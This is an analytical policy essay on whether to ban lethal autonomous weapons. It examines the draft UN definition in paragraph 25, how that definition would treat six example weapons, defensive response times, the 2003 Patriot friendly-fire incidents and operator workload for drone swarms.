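# Lethal autonomous weapons: what a ban would give up, and whether limits on delegation are the better aim

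## What autonomous weapons are and what has been proposed

A lethal autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, identifies and selects targets and applies force to them, usually by firing or exploding, without further human intervention. Campaigners and the press often call these weapons "killer robots", though few look like robots and some are very simple. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, counts landmines among them in its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), because a mine goes off when something touches or approaches it and nobody picks the victim. It also counts the close-in guns that fire on incoming missiles. Diplomats have discussed rules in Geneva since 2014, and in November 2026 they gave themselves two more years, as Anews' *UN sees progress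 on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported.

These weapons all begin an attack in the same way. Sensors measure heat, light, shape, speed, sound or a radio signal, and a fuse or a computer compares the reading with a target profile, a general pattern such as the outline of a tank or the signal of one type of radar. A match triggers the attack. Only some systems use artificial intelligence for the comparison. Either way, the person who activated the weapon knows roughly what kind of thing it will strike, but probably not which one, or exactly when and where.

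Armed forces have so far used most autonomous weapons within narrow limits. According to the ICRC, the usual targets are missiles, radars and warships, and most of the weapons operate where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many are stationary, and a human operator watches almost all of them in real time. Mines are the main exception, and the harm they did to civilians led states to write treaties against them. The ICRC thinks the limits on other autonomous weapons are now loosening too, as armed forces invest in swarms, AI for targeting and weapons that search for their targets.

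### One attack, from detection to impact

Suppose an army wants to destroy the radars that guide an enemy's anti-aircraft missiles. It uses a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead, which circles over an area until a target appears, then dives on it. Before launch, an operator loads the target profile (here, the radio signature of that type of radar), marks a search area and sets how long the aircraft may fly.

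Later, the aircraft's receiver picks up an emission, which is detection. Software matches the signal to the profile, which is identification. If two or three radars in the area match, the software chooses one, which is selection. Then the aircraft dives and the warhead explodes, which is engagement. Identifying, selecting and engaging are the critical functions, and the United Nations' *Rolling Text* (2025), negotiated in Geneva, bases its draft definition on the same three. Other functions, such as navigation, may be automatic without making the aircraft an autonomous weapon.

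A human can intervene at three points in this sequence. In the tightest arrangement, the operator approves each attack. When the software has selected a radar, the munition sends back an image or a bearing and keeps circling until the operator says yes. Specialists call this having a human "in the loop". The nearest Pentagon term is a semi-autonomous weapon, one that engages only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

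Alternatively, the operator can be "on the loop", watching a screen while the munition selects a target and dives on it unaided. The attack goes ahead unless the operator aborts it, which requires enough time to react and a working radio link.

In other cases, the human only launches the weapon, and nobody approves its dive onto the target or can stop it. The operator decides only what class of objects it may attack, in what area and over what period, perhaps hours, before anyone has found a particular radar. Such weapons predate the current interest in AI. Israel's Harpy drone could detect and destroy radar emitters by itself from the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

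In American usage, "autonomous" covers the last two arrangements. The Pentagon's definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), explicitly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, provided they can select and engage targets without further input. American policy does not require the first arrangement, although officials and commentators often assume it does. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) says there is no rule that a human must be in the loop. The Pentagon's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the United States has said it left the phrase vague on purpose because the right level changes with the circumstances.

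How much control a human has over a weapon often depends on how an army chooses to operate it. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision on each target. Just Security points out that a weapon that could be autonomous is therefore operated as a semi-autonomous one. The same drone would count as autonomous if it didn't need the operator's approval.

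### Piloted drones and software that recommends targets

Most military drones are not autonomous weapons, because a remote pilot watches through the drone's camera, chooses the target and fires. Sometimes software takes over for the last part of the flight and steers the drone to the target the pilot chose. Specialists call this terminal guidance, and the ICRC also excludes it from its definition of autonomous weapons because a person has already selected the target.

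It can be very hard to tell from the outside whether a weapon is autonomous or controlled by a human. *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, a WGCU radio report from November 2026, described the AI-assisted weapons in use in Ukraine and Gaza as still under remote human control. Yet Ukrainian intelligence had called a Russian munition, the V2U, autonomous when Russia deployed it in February 2025. There is a similar dispute over Libya, where United Nations investigators reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating fighters with no data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, which the manufacturer denies. Public information often does not establish how much a human did in a given attack, as the Turkish broadcaster Anews notes, so a confident count of autonomous attacks deserves some suspicion.

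Decision-support software sifts surveillance data and proposes targets or courses of action to staff officers, who decide whether to attack and with what. ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* lists these tools separately from autonomous weapons among the military uses of AI. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover them, even where an officer approves the recommendations after a glance. That gap matters to anyone worried about how much machines contribute to the decision, and it may be growing. According to Just Security, AI in the 2026 war in Iran automated or advised on steps that come before and after anyone aims a weapon.

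### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to every weapon, and most of the argument about autonomy concerns three of its principles.

Distinction requires each side to tell combatants from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and to attack only combatants and military objects. The ICRC gives the example of ordinary utility trucks that soldiers have taken over. A weapon whose target profile fits those trucks could just as easily strike trucks of the same shape carrying fleeing civilians.

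Proportionality forbids an attack if its planners should expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. For example, destroying a radar next to a market may be lawful at night, when the stalls are empty, but unlawful at midday, even though the radar, the weapon and its accuracy are the same.

Under the principle of precaution, those who plan and carry out an attack must do what is feasible to spare civilians, which includes checking the target, choosing when to strike and stopping if circumstances change. For example, an officer about to strike a bridge who sees a bus drive onto it should wait for the bus to cross, if feasible.

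All three principles require a judgement about a particular moment, so the human's role matters to lawyers. An operator who approves each attack can judge with the target in view, while someone who only launches the weapon must judge beforehand. On the ICRC's reading, an attack begins when a human activates the weapon, so the commander must be satisfied at that point that every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it operates, would be lawful. The ICRC considers this possible only under strict limits on targets, place and time. Its reading is not settled law, and lawyers disagree about when an attack starts and whether a weapon that strikes five times has carried out five attacks or one.

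### The convention and its consensus rule

States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons or hazards, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. New rules on autonomous weapons could be added as another protocol, which would bind only the states that accepted it. The parties meet every year and hold a larger review conference every five years. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on autonomous weapons, which despite its name is open to every party and to observers. The group drafts texts and makes recommendations, and the parties decide whether to adopt them.

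The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus rather than by vote, so opposition from a single one can prevent agreement, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains. The rule also covers procedure, so a state can hold up a meeting without discussing weapons at all. After Russia objected to the presence of observers in November 2023, the parties held their whole annual meeting in informal mode and negotiated the outcome document behind closed doors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. The 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, as the same monitoring group recorded in its *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

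The usual defence of the CCW's consensus rule is that the convention includes the major military powers, which would be unlikely to stay if a majority could restrict their arsenals against their will. India and Japan both pointed to that membership at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Campaigners reply that a few states have used consensus to block progress, a complaint that Human Rights Watch repeats in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The record gives some support to each side. Consensus produced the ban on blinding lasers in 1995, but it stalled on landmines, and the states that wanted a full ban negotiated the Ottawa Convention outside the CCW, without the objectors.

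The UN General Assembly is the obvious alternative because it can act by majority vote. Stop Killer Robots noted in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that 164 states supported the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023, more than the 126 then party to the CCW. Such a resolution is not binding, but the Assembly could use one to open treaty negotiations.

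### Four positions

A blanket ban would prohibit every weapon that meets the definition, whatever its target or use. Its appeal is moral simplicity. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the AI researcher Stuart Russell argues that adopting a narrower ban would amount to conceding that machines may decide whom to kill. The two-tier approach would prohibit some autonomous weapons outright, chiefly unpredictable ones and those that target people, and restrict the use of the rest. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, both want a binding treaty that takes this approach.

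Non-binding guidelines would describe good practice that each state could choose whether to follow. The United States called for a non-binding code of conduct in 2021, and for the November 2026 conference it proposed a five-year timetable for drafting guidelines, WGCU reported. Relying on existing law would mean adding no new rules, on the ground that IHL already fully governs these weapons. Russia took this position at the September meeting, where its delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control.

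A ban on all autonomous weapons has fewer defenders than the public argument might suggest. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC says outright that it does not aim to ban them all. Even Russell excludes antimissile defences, reasoning that they are autonomous but not lethal because they shoot at missiles, not people. Opponents of a ban warn of losing military advantage, lives that the weapons might have saved, and useful technology that would never be built. Those losses must depend in part on what the ban covers, and exemptions would reduce them.

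The two questions are what a ban would give up and whether limits on delegation are the more useful aim. Such limits are rules on which decisions a machine may take, against which targets, where and for how long.

### Timeline

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* gives most of the dates up to 2025, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the 2026 expert sessions.

- 2014: first informal meeting of experts
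- 2015 and 2016: second and third meetings of experts
- 2016: Fifth Review Conference, which sets up the GGE
- 13–17 November 2017: first GGE session
- November 2019: CCW parties endorse guiding principles
- 13–17 December 2021: Sixth Review Conference
- November 2023: first General Assembly resolution; new GGE mandate
- 2–6 March 2026: first GGE session of the year
- 31 August–4 September 2026: last GGE session under that mandate
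- October 2026: General Assembly committee resolution
- 16–21 November 2026: Seventh Review Conference

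## How the definition decides what a ban would remove

A ban removes only the weapons its definition covers. A wide definition of an autonomous weapon would include guns that warships have carried for decades, while a very narrow one might include nothing that any army owns. Any estimate of what a ban would give up therefore depends on a guess about its wording, and people who disagree about the loss are sometimes thinking of different weapons.

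The closest thing to an agreed definition is paragraph 25 of the report that the Group of Governmental Experts adopted in September 2026. Every party to the CCW accepted the text, which is not binding (Reuters, *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*). Paragraph 25 is only a working "characterization" and prohibits nothing by itself, but treaty negotiators would probably start from it. In the debate of 31 August, Norway's delegate warned that a ceiling is hard to change once states have set it (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

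### What paragraph 25 covers

Under paragraph 25, a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be "capable of" performing all three critical functions, and of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life", without a human operator intervening. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari considers this wording a mixed success.

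Three sub-paragraphs add detail:

- (a) A weapon stays inside the definition even though a human designed it, programmed it or set the characteristics of its potential targets. It falls outside when the personnel planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or "specific group of targets".
- (b) A weapon that can kill stays inside even if an army uses it only to injure people or destroy objects.
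- (c) States may revise the wording later, and may add or remove types of weapon.

### "Capable of" and "loss of life"

On the last evening the Chair read an explanation into the record, and an automatic United Nations transcript of it survives. He said that "is capable of" applies to everything after it, including the manner of engagement. On this reading, the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its primary function or the purpose its designers intended. The group had considered proposals based on design but had not adopted them.

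Those proposals came from China, India and Israel. China's was the narrowest, since it would have covered only systems designed primarily to kill people. Norway objected that intent is hard to prove and that most weapons are not designed specifically to kill. Their makers want some physical effect, which armies then put to various uses. The Chair's example, from the afternoon session and also in the United Nations transcripts, was the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which turned out to be a superb anti-tank weapon.

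The phrase about loss of life came from a separate dispute. The United States, India, Israel and South Korea wanted the opening words to mention lethal force, and Russia at first wanted "causing death to a person". Panama's delegate asked whether an autonomous weapon would fall outside the definition if it attacked a civilian who lost a limb but survived. Norway pointed out that a test based on results could be applied only after the weapon had fired.

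Under the Chair's explanation, a weapon needs only the capacity to kill, which answers both objections. The phrase would then exclude little beyond jammers, surveillance aircraft and other equipment that applies no physical force, because almost anything with a warhead or a gun barrel can kill somebody. China complained during the debate that a device for lighting up a battlefield might qualify, since it could hit a person in extreme circumstances.

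This affects what a ban would remove, because some supporters of a ban, including Russell, rely on the lethality criterion to exempt antimissile defences. As the Chair explained it, paragraph 25 does not exempt them. A ship's close-in gun can kill an aircraft's crew as well as stop a missile, whatever the navy bought it for. A government lawyer could reply that a gun set to fire only at missiles does not engage its target "in a way that results in loss of life". The wording allows that argument, but the Chair's statement counts against it.

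### "Operating together"

Earlier drafts used a stricter phrase. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components. The United States said the phrase did not work for it, and Israel feared the phrase would cover outside information sources that weapons rely on. Russia wanted to be sure the definition covered systems spread across separate units. On 31 August the Chair replaced the phrase with plainer words about components that operate together, and told delegates that the meaning was the same.

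Sari doubts that, arguing that functional integration limited the definition to components that a weapon needs in order to work. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station was not part of the weapon. Components can operate together much more loosely. In a networked force, one sensor may spot a target, another may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. It would then not always be clear in advance which equipment made up the autonomous weapon.

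Sari thinks "capable" widens the definition further, since a single sensor might count merely because it could contribute to an attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of armed conflict, requires the treaty's parties to review the legality of new weapons, and under this definition they might also have to review equipment that is not a weapon.

A ban that followed the same logic seems unlikely to make an army scrap its radars and computers. The definition describes a combination, and a navy that removed the automatic link between a radar and a gun would no longer have that combination. It would keep both machines but lose the speed that the link gave it. Australia also told the meeting that the text was not meant to cover decision-support software that supplies information to an autonomous weapon. Sari's criticism is persuasive about where the boundary lies, but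 it is weaker as evidence that a ban would take away armies' sensors.

### Targets that a human has picked

Much of the argument about what militaries would lose concerns drones with terminal guidance, which steer themselves to a target that an operator has chosen. Paragraph 25 does not cover these drones. France, Italy, Israel and Norway all read the draft that way on 31 August, according to the United Nations transcript. The exclusion was a late addition. In December 2025 the corresponding sub-paragraph provided only that a weapon remains covered when a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. Norway called the version with the exclusion "a marked step back".

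Several participants saw a loophole in the words "specific group of targets". If "all tanks" counted as a specific group, an officer could send a munition to search a wide area for days and choose which tanks to destroy, and it would still fall outside the definition. Pakistan's delegate said the definition would then capture very little, because in practice officers determine groups by their characteristics. The ICRC asked for "group of specific targets" instead, to make clear that each object in the group had to be specific.

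The Chair kept his own word order, saying that the alternative would make "group" superfluous, but he addressed the loophole in his closing explanation. He said that a specific group is one the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they name only a class of targets, and the system decides which members of it to attack, the weapon falls within the definition. He invited comments, and nobody disputed this. But he gave the explanation only orally, and the text is non-binding, so a government that preferred the looser reading could revive it in treaty negotiations.

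A harder problem is the time that may pass between a human's choice and the strike. Suppose an officer picks out one command truck in a photograph at noon and sends a drone to find it. At four o'clock the drone finds the truck parked beside a clinic and attacks. A human chose the target, so the exclusion applies, although nobody has judged whether to attack under those circumstances.

Brazil accepted the exclusion of "fire-and-forget" weapons, which guide themselves after launch but strike fairly soon. But a munition that can circle for hours or days before attacking its assigned target seemed to Brazil no different in practice from an autonomous one. It proposed that a weapon should fall outside the definition only if personnel also determined the time and circumstances of the engagement. Ireland agreed, observing that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer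 the weapon takes to strike.

When the Chair tried adding the words "and the moment of engagement", other states thought the definition would cover weapons they already had. The United Kingdom said that nobody determines the precise moment at which a mine, a loitering munition or a precision-guided weapon meets its target. Singapore made the same point about missiles and torpedoes, and India about cruise missiles. Turkey explained that fewer weapons would escape the definition if they had to meet two conditions instead of one. The United Kingdom preferred "circumstances of engagement" and the United States "the timing of the attack", according to the United Nations transcript. The Chair's closing explanation covered who picks the target but did not address timing.

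None of this covers the ordinary case in which an operator locks a drone on to a truck shortly before impact, unless states read a timing condition as literally as Singapore feared. A ban built on paragraph 25 would therefore remove drones that search for a target, but let armies keep those that finish an attack on a chosen target after jamming has cut the radio link.

### Six weapons under four sets of rules

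Two other sets of rules help show how much depends on the wording. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to prohibit autonomous weapons that people trigger or whose target profile represents people, and to restrict the rest to military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. The American categories come from Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which sets policy for US forces and bans nothing. Unlike paragraph 25, the Pentagon's definition, quoted in Conn (2016), applies whether or not a weapon is lethal.

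The table applies each set of rules to six weapons. The gun is in automatic mode, and the radar-hunting munition carries the profile of a type of radar instead of the location of a particular one.

| Weapon | Paragraph 25 | Blanket ban on everything inside paragraph 25 | ICRC proposal | US category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-vehicle mine | Disputed | Banned if inside | Only against tanks and similar objects | Directive excludes mines |
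| Ship's close-in defence gun | Inside on the Chair's explanation, but contested | Banned | Allowed against missiles | Autonomous, operator-supervised |
| Radar-hunting loitering munition | Inside | Banned | Allowed against military radars | Autonomous |
| Drone that follows a human-picked vehicle | Outside | Not banned | Outside; existing law applies | Semi-autonomous |
| Drone that finds its own vehicles | Inside | Banned | Allowed against tanks, but not ordinary trucks | Autonomous |
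| Drone that finds people | Inside | Banned | Banned | Autonomous |

A mine may not meet the definition, because a fuse that reacts to weight or magnetism does not obviously "identify" anything. The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, and Chile noted that the definition is not limited to artificial intelligence. But Norway recalled that identification had once been an alternative criterion, and said it had made a big concession in accepting that a weapon must perform all three listed functions. That change helps states that want to keep their mines. China could also argue that mines are excluded, since it told the group that "emerging technologies" should not include weapons that have existed for a long time and that treaties already regulate.

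As for the gun, Czechia asked the group to avoid any reading that would automatically cover air and missile defences, or the active protection systems that shoot down projectiles heading for a vehicle. A navy might be able to rely on the exclusion in some cases. If the crew see six missiles on the radar and then switch the gun to automatic, they can argue that they have determined a specific group of targets. The argument is much weaker if they leave the gun on automatic all night in case of an attack.

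Drones that find their own targets may already be in use in Ukraine. In July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Operators had programmed it to fly to the area, but its onboard AI reportedly chose the object to attack, according to Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), which drew on New York Times reporting. Ukrainian investigators and other experts found a commercial Nvidia chip in the wreckage, and the drone could operate without parts for remote piloting. This suggests that nobody steered it at the end, but doesn't rule out that somebody had marked the petrol station before launch. Paragraph 25 would cover the drone if the software chose the station, but not if a human did. The deaths and the duty under existing law not to attack civilians would be the same in both cases.

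In the table, the blanket ban removes at least four of the six weapons. The ICRC's proposal removes only the drone that finds people, so a government has little reason to oppose it out of worry about its ships or radar-hunting weapons. The government would still lose some military capability, because soldiers often travel in vehicles that look like civilian ones, and autonomous drones could not attack those.

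### Weapons whose autonomy can be switched on

The same drone may be able to follow a vehicle picked by a human or find one itself, depending on its settings, although the table lists each weapon as if it did only one thing. Anduril's Altius, the drone in Just Security's example, is one such aircraft.

Paragraph 25 is confusing about whether the definition covers such drones. Its opening words refer to what a system can do, and the Chair said that any system with the capability is included when used. On those statements alone, the definition would cover every drone with an autonomous mode, even if an army never turned that mode on. A ban would then stop that army from using the drone at all, even under close human control.

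The exclusion in sub-paragraph (a), however, depends on what the personnel do in a particular attack. A drone that cannot select targets is already outside the opening words, so an exclusion based only on capability would have almost nothing to exclude. It makes more sense as a rule about drones that can select targets but whose operators selected the target themselves. The same drone would then be outside the definition when an operator picks each vehicle and inside it when the software does. Its status might even change during a flight, if it loses the chosen truck behind some trees and locks on to a different one that no human picked.

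On this reading, a ban would forbid one way of using the drone, but armies could keep the aircraft. The rest of the report supports this reading, since the final version dropped its references to design and development, as Human Rights Watch noted with regret in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Turkey went further and put on record that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activity. A ban on use alone would require armies to give up fairly little in peacetime, but it would also reassure a rival less, because they could still switch on the autonomous mode.

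### Too broad and too narrow

A drafter can define these weapons too broadly or too narrowly. A blanket ban with a broad definition would outlaw the close-in guns that navies use against missiles, along with old radar-hunting munitions such as the Harpy. Neither prompted the campaign against killer robots. Many governments would refuse to sign a treaty that took away these weapons in order to prohibit drones that hunt people. Opponents are right that a ban of this sort would sacrifice a lot of military capability.

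If the definition is too narrow, a ban may cover almost no weapons. Under China's design test, a manufacturer could describe a drone as an anti-vehicle weapon and sell it freely, even if it killed everyone inside the vehicles it chose. South Africa suggested covering only systems that can "positively" identify a target, hoping this would make them more reliable. Norway replied that this would leave out weapons too crude to identify anything with confidence, which are more worrying. With the loophole for "all tanks" as well, a treaty could ban autonomous weapons without removing any that armies now have, so they would give up almost nothing and the ban would bring almost no benefit.

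Stop Killer Robots told Reuters that states had substantially diluted the text in the last hours, but this is only partly true of the definition. The sentence excluding human-picked targets did narrow the definition, but it was already in the draft when the final session began. The added words about loss of life narrow it little if the Chair's explanation is correct, and "operating together" may have widened it.

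Norway preferred a definition that was too broad to one that was too narrow. It was willing to include close-in guns, since they raise no particular concern about human control and later rules could treat them leniently. Pakistan and Chile also stressed that including a weapon in the definition does not decide whether states should prohibit it. A broad definition works when different rules can apply to different weapons. A blanket ban makes everything inside the definition unlawful, so the definition itself must exempt each gun or missile that a government wants to keep. Even the obvious exemption, for "defensive" weapons, would be unreliable because a weapon's use can change, as it did when crews of the 88-millimetre gun, a defensive weapon, aimed it at tanks.

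## Fast attacks and large numbers of weapons

Opponents of a ban often argue that waiting for a human would be a mistake when an attack arrives too fast for anyone to approve a response, or when an army has more weapons than people to direct them. Groves (2015), in *The U.S. Should Oppose the U.N.’s Attempt to Ban Autonomous Weapons*, began a list of existing autonomous weapons with the Phalanx, a ship's close-in gun. Hitoshi Nasu and Christopher Korpela, who teach at the US military academy at West Point, argue more broadly in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Stop the “Stop the Killer Robot” Debate* that states which accept a ban would lose a technology that could decide a future war, in which speed and accuracy will be critical.

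### How long a ship has

A missile that skims the waves stays below the horizon until it is close to its target. The greatest distance at which a ship's radar can detect it, in kilometres, is roughly 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly around the Earth, and the factor of 4.12 allows for this. With a radar 20 metres up and a missile flying at 5 metres, the distance is about 28 km.

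At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in 92 seconds. At 900 metres per second, it takes 31 seconds. If an officer needs 10 seconds to look at each missile on the screen and approve an interception, the officer can approve nine interceptions before the slower missiles hit, but only three before the faster ones do.

| Height of radar | Speed of missile | Distance at detection | Time to impact | Approvals at 10 seconds each |
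|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 300 m/s | 27.6 km | 92 s | 9 |
| 20 m | 900 m/s | 27.6 km | 31 s | 3 |
| 1,000 m | 300 m/s | 139.5 km | 465 s | 46 |
| 1,000 m | 900 m/s | 139.5 km | 155 s | 15 |

These figures overstate how many approvals the officer has time for, because they leave out the time the radar takes to establish a track and the interceptor takes to reach the missile. If those steps use up 20 seconds, the numbers in the first two rows fall to seven and one. Putting the radar on an aircraft a kilometre up, as in the lower half of the table, gives the officer five times as much warning. A second officer could double the number of approvals, and one officer could approve a whole salvo with a single decision if it is obvious what the salvo is.

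A trained crew can plausibly decide how to respond to a missile in ten seconds. The destroyer USS Carney spent about six months in 2023 and 2024 shooting down missiles and drones that the Houthi movement had launched from Yemen. Its commander told reporters that an engagement with an anti-ship ballistic missile lasted between nine and 20 seconds (Stancy, *Inside the USS Carney’s harrowing and unprecedented deployment*). The crew managed to make decisions in that time, but they averaged only about two engagements a week (51 in total). The busiest engagements were harder, including one in December in which the ship shot down 14 drones, and a navy has to plan for a day when a dozen fast missiles arrive together.

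So the claim about speed is correct for this kind of defence. Requiring a human to approve each interception would sometimes mean losing the ship.

### How crews supervise automatic defences

The US Navy's Aegis system and the US Army's Patriot do similar jobs at sea and on land, using radars, computers and interceptor missiles. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares their settings. In the most manual setting, sailors or soldiers identify each radar track by its position, speed, radio emissions and response to an automatic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to recognise. In an intermediate setting, the computer identifies the threats, but a person must fire. In the automatic setting, the system fires at anything that meets parameters the crew have set, unless somebody stops it.

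When a weapon is in automatic mode, its crew exercises control mainly beforehand, by choosing the parameters and deciding when to switch the mode on. How much people do after that depends on the organisation. The Navy has several qualified sailors help identify a track even when the computer could do it alone, whereas Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default.

American policy treats these defences leniently. New autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior Pentagon officials before development and again before use. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a supervised system can skip that review if it protects a deployed drone, or if it protects a base or a crewed vehicle or ship from a time-critical attack or a saturation attack, meaning one with too many missiles for the defence to handle one by one. In every case, the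 system may select only "materiel targets", which excludes people.

Some campaigners are not very worried about these systems either. The Dutch peace organisation PAX notes in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) that the Phalanx and its Dutch counterpart, the Goalkeeper, have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than other autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* points to narrow limits on their use, like those the ICRC describes.

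### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The main documented failure of these defences came during the invasion of Iraq, when Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an insider's account of the system. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's later study of what its crews had done wrong.

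The Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. Patriot units had no general air defence role in that war, but they could defend themselves against such missiles, so the battery fired. Accounts differ on how much of this was automated. CSET states that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* says automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the loss of the Tornado. But according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between the classification and the aircraft's destruction. The crew had time to check again, and the extra identification query that the battery sent did not correct the mistake.

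Commanders then wanted a check before any further launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until a crew made it ready. Some days later, a battery reported a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later blamed on electromagnetic interference between radars. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for a possible launch. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked on to the F/A-18. Hawley doubts that the crew knew they had fired at an aircraft.

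The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, blamed poor identification equipment and weak communications as well as the Patriot's "largely automatic" operating protocol. It also pointed out that in 30 days the Patriots faced nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The two wrongful shootings amounted to only about one in 20,000 sorties, but they made up almost a fifth of the Patriots' 11 engagements because real targets were so rare.

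The same board judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine missiles. Eight of the engagements certainly succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The board thought that a heavy missile attack would require the automatic protocol, but that it was poorly suited to the skies over Iraq. Hawley had come to a similar view much earlier. Studies he worked on before the Patriot entered service in 1984 found the automatic mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, because the software handled ambiguous situations badly. The first guidance to crews was not to use it. The Army changed its mind after the automatic mode seemed to work well against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War.

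Hawley explains why putting a person in front of the screen does not solve this. Nothing happens for almost the whole day, and the operator gradually stops checking a system that always seems to be right. When it is wrong, the operator has to work out the situation from scratch in a minute or less. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic. The Army changed its training and added checks on engagement decisions, but in later tests crews still made the same kinds of mistakes when events did not follow the script.

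After a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 over Iraq in 2003, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Permission would often have arrived too late to stop a ballistic missile, so this effectively took the Patriot out of the war. The restriction did no harm because Iraq fired no more missiles that the Patriots needed to stop. Requiring human approval for every shot could do much more harm against an enemy that still had such missiles.

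People also make this sort of mistake without automatic firing. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to CSET, Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, under stress, reported a military one descending. In December 2024 another cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired at two American jets over the Red Sea after its crew took them for hostile. It hit one, and both aircrew ejected. Nobody ordered a ceasefire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The ship's identification and data-sharing equipment had been failing for weeks, and U.S. Fleet Forces Command also blamed a lack of joint training.

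During the war with Iran in March 2026, the Kuwaiti military mistakenly shot down three American F-15s, whose six aircrew all survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed this to Kuwaiti air defences, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that investigators suspected at least one crewed fighter. These cases count against the idea that human approval would have reliably prevented what happened in 2003, but they do not establish whether humans or machines err more often, because that would require knowing how many correct decisions each had made.

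### How many weapons one operator can direct

The second claimed advantage is that autonomy reduces the number of operators needed. A remote pilot can usually fly only one drone at a time, so a thousand drones in the air need a thousand pilots. If the drones fly themselves and need a person only to approve attacks, one operator can oversee many of them.

The number of drones one operator can supervise depends on how often each drone finds a possible target and how long the operator needs to check it. Suppose each drone reports a possible target every 10 minutes and each check takes 30 seconds. One operator can then handle at most 20 drones, so a thousand drones need 50 operators. This assumes the reports are spread out evenly. If a hundred drones reach a battlefield at the same moment and each reports a possible target, one operator needs 50 minutes to check them all, and many of the targets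 will have moved by then. Ten operators could check them in five minutes.

An army can eliminate the queue by removing the approval, but it can also shorten the queue by choosing targets in advance. Whether someone has already chosen the targets matters more here than the number of weapons in the air. If an officer has marked 40 parked aircraft on a satellite image, a hundred drones can fly to them without any further decision about what to attack, and under paragraph 25 the drones would not count as autonomous weapons.

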